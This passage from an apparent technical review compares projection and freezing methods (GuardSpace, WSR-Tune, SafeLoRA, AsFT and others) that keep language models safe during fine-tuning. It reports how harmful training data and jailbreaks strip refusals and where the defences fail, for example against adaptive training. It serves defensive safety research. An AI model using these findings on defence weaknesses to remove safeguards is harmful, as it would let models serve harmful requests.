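The same work identifies a problem that more complicated merging rules have and plain addition doesn't. TIES-Merging, for example, assigns each weight a positive or negative sign and discards updates with the opposite sign. Changing one part of an update can reverse the assigned sign and so change how the rule merges the other part, even though the two parts are perpendicular.

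### Why the results differ

The three methods that target orthogonality most directly enforce different conditions and measure success differently.

| Method | What is perpendicular | When | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal Adaptation | Two adapters' input directions | Before training | Recognizable faces |
| OrthoReg | Changes within one update | During training | Accuracy on each task |
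| Orthogonal Monte Carlo Dropout | Two adapters' outputs | After training | Preferred image of both concepts |

Timing probably explains part of the difference. With a constraint during training, the optimizer can search for a solution that satisfies it, while a random mask removes half of a solution already found. But timing can't explain all of it, because Gram-Schmidt seems to help even when applied after training. It removes only what the updates share, whereas the mask removes entries regardless of what they do.

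Similarity between tasks matters too. Po and colleagues merged human faces, which they describe as especially prone to interference. According to *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Xiong and colleagues made task vectors more similar without changing each one's performance on its own task, and the merged model collapsed. So strong overlap can be harmful, but reducing a small overlap to zero may achieve little.

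The choice of test inputs may matter most. OrthoReg's accuracy tests use images from one task at a time, as the definition of disentanglement requires. Zhang and colleagues asked for two concepts in one image, so both adapters had to act on the same input. A model could pass the first test and fail the second. A version of the second test for refusal would use prompts that combine the new task with a harmful request, such as a math problem about making a weapon.

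A formula from Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, shows why the inputs matter. It applies to a linear output layer on fixed features φ(x) that has learned task A perfectly. If a later update changes the layer's weights by Δ, the squared-error loss on task A rises by

½ΔᵀΣΔ

where Σ is the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over task A's inputs. This is half the average squared change in the output on those inputs. The angle between Δ and task A's own update doesn't appear in it.

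Suppose task A's update is (1, 1) and task B's is (1, −1). These updates are orthogonal, but B's can still change the output on task A's inputs. It changes the output by 1 − 1 = 0 on an input with features (1, 1), but by 1 on an input with features (1, 0). Störk merged models for five rotations of handwritten digits using a method that accounted for each task's inputs. The merged model reached 88.5% accuracy, close to the 90.3% of separate models. The loss remaining after merging was 0.032, compared with 0.38 for a merge that used the ordinary inner product.

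## Tests of fine-tuning methods that protect safety by projection

Störk's merged model worked well because the merging method accounted for each task's inputs. The best results for projection in safe fine-tuning also come from a method that accounts for inputs. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* presents GuardSpace, which stops a LoRA adapter from responding to the activations that harmful prompts produce. In tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat learned the new task and stayed almost as safe as before fine-tuning, even when a fifth of the training examples were harmful.

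### How GuardSpace works

GuardSpace needs a safety-trained model and a few hundred harmful prompts. It prepares each layer as follows:

1. It runs the prompts through the model and records the layer's input at every word position. If these inputs are the columns of a matrix X, it computes C = XXᵀ. This covariance matrix is large along directions that harmful prompts use heavily and zero along directions they never use.
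2. It multiplies the layer's weights W by C and splits the result into pieces by singular value decomposition. It then multiplies each piece by the inverse of C, which turns it into a piece of the original weights. The strongest pieces contribute most to the layer's output on harmful prompts.
3. It freezes the strong pieces and uses the 128 weakest as the starting values of the adapter matrices B and A.
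4. It finds the eigenvectors of C whose eigenvalues are zero. These span the null space, the set of directions that none of the recorded inputs use.
5. It multiplies the adapter by I − P, where P projects onto the directions that the recorded inputs do use. The adapter then contributes BA(I − P), which gives zero on every recorded input. GuardSpace also subtracts the adapter's starting contribution from the frozen weights, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins.

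For example, suppose the harmful prompts produce the inputs (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Then C has 4, 1 and 0 on its diagonal, and the third direction is the only one the harmful inputs don't use. If training gives the adapter the row (3, 5, 7), the projection reduces it to (0, 0, 7). The projected row outputs 0 for both harmful inputs and 14 for a math activation of (1, 1, 2).

This is input-side orthogonality, so the layer-by-layer argument from the theory section applies if the null space is exact and every trained layer is protected this way.

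The projection also limits what the adapter can learn from harmful training examples. The gradients for A and B both contain the factor (I − P)x, which is close to zero when x resembles a recorded harmful input. A harmful request in the training data should therefore have little effect on the adapter, at least at the word positions of the request itself.

### GuardSpace's results

The GuardSpace paper fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples from one of three tasks, replacing 10% of them with harmful examples in the main tests. A classifier then measured the share of unsafe replies to harmful prompts. The table shows the results for grade-school math. SafeLoRA and AsFT are earlier methods that keep updates close to the direction of safety training.

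| Method | Unsafe replies, clean data | Unsafe replies, 10% harmful data | Unsafe replies, 20% harmful data | Math accuracy, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 8.8% | 56.0% | 60.0% | 23.8% |
| SafeLoRA | 8.8% | 36.0% | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| AsFT | 2.4% | 14.4% | 20.8% | 26.0% |
| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 3.6% | 2.4% | 28.0% |

Before fine-tuning, 2.4% of the model's replies were unsafe and its math accuracy was 13.8%. GuardSpace kept the model close to its original safety at every level of contamination, while AsFT protected it less as the share of harmful data grew.

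The abstract of *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* describes the reduction in the rate of unsafe replies from 14.4% to 3.6% as an average, but both figures come from one condition, math training with 10% harmful data. Averaged over all three tasks, the rate was 8.1% with AsFT and 2.4% with GuardSpace.

Nearly all the safety scores are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests a test of 250 prompts. On a test of that size, GuardSpace's 3.6% would be 9 unsafe replies and AsFT's 14.4% would be 36, a difference too large to dismiss as chance. With clean data, AsFT would lead by one reply.

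The two-point gain in math accuracy is weaker evidence. GuardSpace's adapters had rank 128 and AsFT's had rank 8, so GuardSpace had much more capacity to learn the task.

An ablation test, which removes one part of a method at a time, shows that the null-space projection provides most of the protection. Without it, unsafe replies rose from 3.6% to 52.0%, almost as high as with ordinary LoRA. So freezing the weights that matter most for harmful prompts did little on its own to prevent unsafe replies, much as Wei and colleagues found when they froze safety weights. Replacing the special starting values with LoRA's usual ones raised unsafe replies only to 5.2% and lowered math accuracy from 28.0% to 26.2%.

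GuardSpace also made two other models safer when they were trained on the contaminated math data. In Qwen-2-7B, it reduced unsafe replies from 30.0% with ordinary LoRA to 3.2%, and math accuracy fell by only one point. In Gemma-2-9B, it reduced them from 50.0% to 2.8%, but SafeInstr, which adds safety examples to the training data, did better overall because it also reached 2.8% and had higher math accuracy (76.2% against 70.2%).

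### Whether GuardSpace's null space is really null

GuardSpace's exact guarantee depends on eigenvalues that are exactly zero, but *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* gives no cutoff for deciding which eigenvalues count as zero. An adapter can learn nothing if the protected activations span a layer's whole input space. Most layers of Llama-2-7B have 4,096 inputs, and GuardSpace's 520 prompts would supply more activations than that even if they averaged only eight word positions each.

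The adapter did learn, so either the activations left some directions completely unused or the implementation treated small eigenvalues as zero. The second explanation is plausible because *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* found that the eigenvalues drop steeply in the same model. In that case, the protection would be only approximate, as in Gradient Projection Memory.

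The number of prompts also affects safety. With 120 prompts, 24.8% of replies were unsafe after math training. With more than 220, the rate leveled off at 4% to 6%, while math accuracy stayed about the same. A few hundred prompts seem to cover most of the directions that the test prompts used, and learning math didn't seem to require them.

#### Calibration prompts and test prompts

The GuardSpace team describes the harmful prompts in its test as previously unseen but doesn't name the collection they came from. If they were the same calibration prompts used to build the projection, the results would be weak evidence of how the method handles new requests. The source of the calibration prompts is also unclear. The team calls it RealToxicityPrompts, but the paper's citation and download link lead to SORRY-Bench, a different collection.

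Two other experiments support the claim that protection carries over to new prompts. In one, the team built the projection from AdvBench, OR-Bench, RealToxicityPrompts, or an equal mixture of the three, and every version was safer than AsFT. In the other, they tested attacks from HEx-PHI, which they hadn't used for calibration. With the projection, the attack success rate stayed near its lowest level through eight passes over the training data. Without it, the rate exceeded 20% after six or seven passes.

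GuardSpace gave useful protection in these tests, but its exact guarantee still covers only the recorded prompts. It also covers only the first word of each reply, because the recorded inputs come only from prompts.

The protection also works only if whoever runs the training uses it. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can enforce a projection, but the developer of a downloadable model can't make other people use one.

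### Freezing weights in a different basis

WSR-Tune, the method in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, also uses activations to decide what to protect, but it freezes selected weights instead of projecting the whole update. It first changes the basis, the set of directions used to describe the weights, and then chooses which weights to freeze.

Suppose harmful prompts produce activations along (0.6, 0.8), and a row of the weight matrix has two weights. If we freeze the first weight, training can still change the second. Raising the second by 1 changes the layer's output on the activation (0.6, 0.8) by 0.8.

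We can also describe the same row with two new coefficients, one for the direction (0.6, 0.8) and one for the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). If we freeze the first coefficient, training can change the row only along (0.8, −0.6). This doesn't affect the harmful activation, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

WSR-Tune takes its new directions from the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which it computes over word positions in both harmful prompts and the refusals that follow them. It then scores every coefficient by the size of the safety loss's gradient, freezes the top 10% in each layer, and trains the rest. Each frozen coefficient prevents one of the layer's outputs from changing its response to one input direction. The method therefore applies input-side orthogonality separately to each output, so it can protect a direction for one output but not another.

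The WSR-Tune team first compared the two bases on a Llama-2-7B model that they had trained for safety and then fine-tuned on another task. They measured attack success on AdvBench, averaged over plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak:

| Weights frozen | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 53.84% |
| 10%, original basis | 33.95% |
| 30%, original basis | 21.44% |
| 50%, original basis | 18.43% |
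| 10%, new basis | 14.67% |

Freezing 10% in the new basis thus protected the model better than freezing half the weights in the original one.

The advantage was much smaller for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already trained for safety. After harmless math training, attack success was 20.8% with nothing frozen, 9.2% with important weights frozen in the original basis, and 6.9% with important weights frozen in the new basis. Math accuracy was 41.2%, 40.4% and 39.0%, in the same order. Most of the improvement therefore came from freezing important weights. Switching to the new basis lowered attack success by another 2.3 points and math accuracy by 1.4 points.

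That difference could be noise, since all the runs used the same random seed. Minor changes to the method had effects of similar size. For example, attack success was 8.8% when the team computed the basis from half of the safety data and 6.1% when they used a quarter.

Freezing 1% of the coefficients worked about as well as freezing 10%, with attack success rates of 6.8% and 6.9%, respectively. Perhaps the top 1% contains most of what matters for safety. The new basis might also help without any freezing, because the team trained with a version of Adam, whose steps depend on the basis. A run in the new basis with nothing frozen would help separate these explanations, but all the published tests froze at least 1%.

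The WSR-Tune team also measured how well the frozen coefficients separate safety from math. On examples not used to build the basis, the protected directions contained 53% of the squared size of the safety activations and 36% for the math activations. In the original basis, the figures were 32% and 29%. The new basis made protection more selective, but safety and math still shared many directions, as Ponkshe and colleagues would expect.

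On plain AdvBench requests, attack success was zero even after ordinary math training of Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the damage and the protection against it appeared only under jailbreaks. In newer models, there was also less damage to prevent. WSR-Tune reduced attack success from 3.6% to 2.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 5.4% to 5.0% in Gemma-2-9B.

### Projecting toward safety training

GuardSpace removes the part of an update that responds to harmful inputs. SafeLoRA (2024) instead takes the updates from ordinary LoRA training and, in some layers, keeps only the part that lies in the alignment subspace described earlier, which comes from the difference between aligned and unaligned weights.

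SafeLoRA projects the weight update on the output side of the layer and keeps the part that lies inside its subspace. GuardSpace projects on the input side and keeps the part that lies outside the space of harmful inputs.

AsFT (2025) takes its alignment direction from the same difference in weights as SafeLoRA, but it acts during fine-tuning. It penalizes the part of the update orthogonal to that direction.

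SaLoRA, also from 2025, instead applies its projection on the output side. It keeps the adapter's output orthogonal to features that the original model produces for safety.

The WSR-Tune team compared all three with ordinary LoRA on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using harmless math data. WSR-LoRA is their own method, adapted for LoRA.

| Method | Attack success | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 25.9% | 36.2% |
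| SafeLoRA | 8.3% | 31.1% |
| AsFT | 5.3% | 19.7% |
| SaLoRA | 30.8% | 38.7% |
| WSR-LoRA | 7.4% | 33.5% |

SaLoRA gave no protection in this test, and it was slightly less safe than ordinary LoRA in the two Llama 3 models that the team tested. The GuardSpace team left SaLoRA out of their comparisons because it did worse than every other method. We might expect these results if output-side orthogonality is too weak to protect safety, but both teams were testing a competitor's method and may not have found its best settings.

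In the WSR-Tune team's tests, AsFT was the safest method but learned the least, with math accuracy 16 points below ordinary LoRA. In GuardSpace's tests, AsFT was slightly more accurate than ordinary LoRA. Both teams used the same penalty strength, but the WSR-Tune team trained more of the weight matrices and used a learning rate six times higher. AsFT's effect on accuracy therefore seems to depend heavily on the training setup.

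The success of SafeLoRA and AsFT is hard to reconcile with Ponkshe and colleagues' results for alignment directions. But both methods also suppress a large part of the fine-tuning update. If fine-tuning damages safety, undoing most of the fine-tuning should make the model safer, whichever directions the method uses.

### Separating direction from size

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested this explanation with a size-matched control. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples until it refused almost nothing, then repaired it with a projection similar to SafeLoRA's. For the control, they scaled down each layer's original update to the length of the projected update, without changing its direction.

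The projection greatly shrinks the update. If V is the difference between the aligned and unaligned weights, the projection multiplies the update by VVᵀ and divides the result by the square of V's largest singular value. For example, if V has singular values of 10, 5 and 1, the part of the update along the strongest direction keeps its full size, but the other two parts shrink to 1/4 and 1/100 of their original sizes. In the experiments, the strictest setting left 8% to 17% of the update's length.

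The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model refused after each treatment, with ranges over three training runs. The broader training changed all seven types of weight matrix over five passes, and the narrower training changed only the attention matrices over three passes. The original model refused 92% to 96% of the harmful requests.

| Treatment of the update | Broader training | Narrower training |
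|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Projection onto alignment directions | 88–96% | 80–94% |
| Shrinking to the same length | 48–78% | 28–70% |
| Projection onto a random subspace | 2–36% | 2–22% |

Shrinking the update alone restored a large share of the refusals, so much of the benefit came from the update's smaller size. But projection did better in both cases, so the update's direction also mattered. The random subspace is a less useful control because it left 42% to 46% of the update's length.

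Against training designed to defeat defenses, projection did no better than simple shrinking.

Because the training data was entirely harmful, this experiment doesn't show how much useful learning the projection would preserve. An operation that removes more than 80% of an update's length could easily remove most of what a customer wanted the model to learn. SafeLoRA lost five points of math accuracy in the WSR-Tune tests, which suggests that the loss of useful learning can be moderate when the method projects only some layers.

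In another experiment, Lee and colleagues removed the two strongest singular directions from each layer's update. After short training of the attention matrices, this restored refusals to between 76% and 100% in four models, while removing two random directions never restored them to more than 26%. But the random directions carried less of the update, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of direction from the effect of size. The repair got weaker with longer training. When all seven types of matrix were trained, the repaired Llama model refused 85% of requests after one pass over the data and 34% after eight.

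Shrinkage is a less likely explanation for GuardSpace's results, because GuardSpace preserved math accuracy as well as safety. Still, its tests lack a size-matched control, such as a null space of the same size built from harmless prompts. If that control protected refusal equally well, the protection wouldn't depend on using harmful prompts.

#### A penalty inside the refusal subspace

RefusalGuard (Asif and Amiri) freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to its activations. It penalizes each edit by the squared length of its component in the refusal subspace, multiplied by a chosen constant. Unlike a strict projection, this penalty allows edits within the refusal subspace if they reduce the task loss enough.

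After Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on ten harmful examples, attacks on three benchmarks succeeded 1% to 3% of the time with the projection method, compared with 68% to 75% with ordinary LoRA. But the harmfulness scores, noted earlier, were less favorable.

Unconstrained edits also damaged refusal quickly, so the penalty seems to help. But with the penalty, math accuracy in both models was about 9 or 10 points lower than with ordinary LoRA. The ten training examples contained no math, so the penalty can't have caused this gap by stopping the models from learning math. The edits may instead have damaged existing abilities outside the refusal subspace. Asif and Amiri didn't compare penalized edits with unpenalized edits of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the protection comes from the edits' direction rather than their size.

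### Protecting general ability from safety training

Projection can also protect a model's general abilities while it learns to be safe. Safety training often makes models worse at other things, which researchers call the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OGPSA to reduce this tax. The method resembles Orthogonal Gradient Descent with the old and new tasks reversed.

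OGPSA computes one loss gradient from a small set of examples about helpfulness and another from examples about truthfulness. It removes both gradient directions from each safety gradient and recomputes them every few steps. The guarantee is first-order and covers only the losses on these examples. Sun and colleagues disclaim any broader guarantee.

The tests of OGPSA used two models, each trained on safety data, first with example answers and then with pairs of better and worse answers. OGPSA raised the average gain over the original model from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. These averages are misleading because they combine percentage changes on ten benchmarks, and a tiny change on a benchmark with a very low starting score can dominate the result.

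SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, has this effect. The original Llama model answered 1.9% of the questions correctly. Ordinary safety training reduced this to 0.28%, and OGPSA raised it to 3.28%. That three-point difference adds 15.8 points to the average gain, which is 13.2 points in total. Without SimpleQA, ordinary safety training would have the higher average, at 31.4% against OGPSA's 28.6%.

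Scores on individual tests give better evidence for OGPSA. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, ordinary safety training lowered the Llama model's score from 67.3% to 43.3%, while OGPSA lowered it only to 57.7%. The Qwen model's score fell from 64.3% to 51.9% with ordinary training and to 64.0% with OGPSA. However, OGPSA also reduced safety somewhat. On one safety test, WildChat, the Llama model scored 45.8% with OGPSA and 59.4% without it.

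OGPSA removes only two directions from a space with billions of dimensions. If safety gradients were random, this would have almost no effect. The improvement on IFEval therefore suggests that the gradients for safety and general ability overlap much more than random vectors would, at least in those two directions.

#### When directions need refreshing

Sun and colleagues also tested OGPSA using only the gradients from the start of training. In a Qwen model trained on pairs of answers, SimpleQA accuracy was 3.35% when they recomputed the gradients every five steps, 1.50% when they never did, and 1.57% with no projection, so the benefit on this test depended on recomputing them. Results on other tests were mixed, and the version that never recomputed the gradients had the best MMLU score.

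GuardSpace never updates its projection, yet attack success on HEx-PHI stayed low through eight passes over the data. This is evidence against the claim by Springer and colleagues that static projection protects only temporarily. Input-side protection has an advantage here because it keeps the activations of protected prompts the same, so the directions recorded at the start remain accurate for those prompts. Directions recorded from gradients can become inaccurate, because a gradient also depends on how later layers use an activation, which training can change.

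Two other recent methods use gradients for the more common goal of protecting safety from new tasks. According to *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, the method in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) filters out task gradients that conflict with safety. SafeAnchor (2026), which is for models that learn several subjects in sequence, combines constraints based on Fisher information with corrective replay.

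### Freezing layers and accidental contamination

Freezing a layer is stricter than any projection, since an update of zero meets every orthogonality condition on weight updates. To choose which layers to freeze, Lee and colleagues trained six models on harmful examples, then replaced the activations at one layer of each damaged model with those of the original model. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals returned when they did this at layer 15 or later, so the later layers could still produce refusals if they received the original model's activations.

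Freezing the earlier layers did not protect refusal, although the previous result seems to suggest that it would. When Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of the Llama model's 32 layers and repeated the training with 100 harmful examples, the model refused at most 1% of harmful requests. The other five models, frozen at depths chosen in the same way, refused at most 4%. In the frozen Llama model, refusals now returned only when the researchers replaced activations at layer 27 or 28. The early layers still produced their original activations, but training had changed how the later layers responded to them.

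The experiment distinguishes where a behavior can be restored from where it can be protected. It also helps explain why Wei and colleagues had little success freezing safety weights. GuardSpace avoids this particular gap by applying its projection at each layer where it trains an adapter.

Freezing made some replies less harmful, even though the models rarely refused. A safety classifier rated 89% to 95% of OLMo-2-13B's replies as unsafe without freezing and 23% to 63% with it. Many of the safe replies repeated the request and then commented that it was illegal or unethical, which the refusal measure didn't count as refusal.

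With only five harmful examples, the Llama model refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests with freezing and 0% to 5% without it. When Lee and colleagues froze the same number of layers at the other end of the model, it refused 16% to 24%, so the choice of layers mattered.

This could help a company whose customer accidentally includes a few harmful examples in a dataset. Lee and colleagues simulated such cases with 100 training examples, most of them ordinary instructions:

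| Harmful examples out of 100 | Refusals without freezing | Refusals with early layers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10% | 74–92% |
| 15 | 0–2% | 8–14% |
| 35 | 0–2% | 0–4% |

The frozen model still learned the ordinary task in all three cases, though slightly less well than the unfrozen one. But it lost most of its protection with 15 harmful examples. The number of harmful examples may matter more than their percentage, because five harmful examples on their own gave a similar result to five mixed with 95 ordinary ones. A dataset of 10,000 examples with 5% contamination would contain 500 harmful ones. GuardSpace still protected the model with 200 harmful examples out of 1,000, though that test used an older model and different harmful data.
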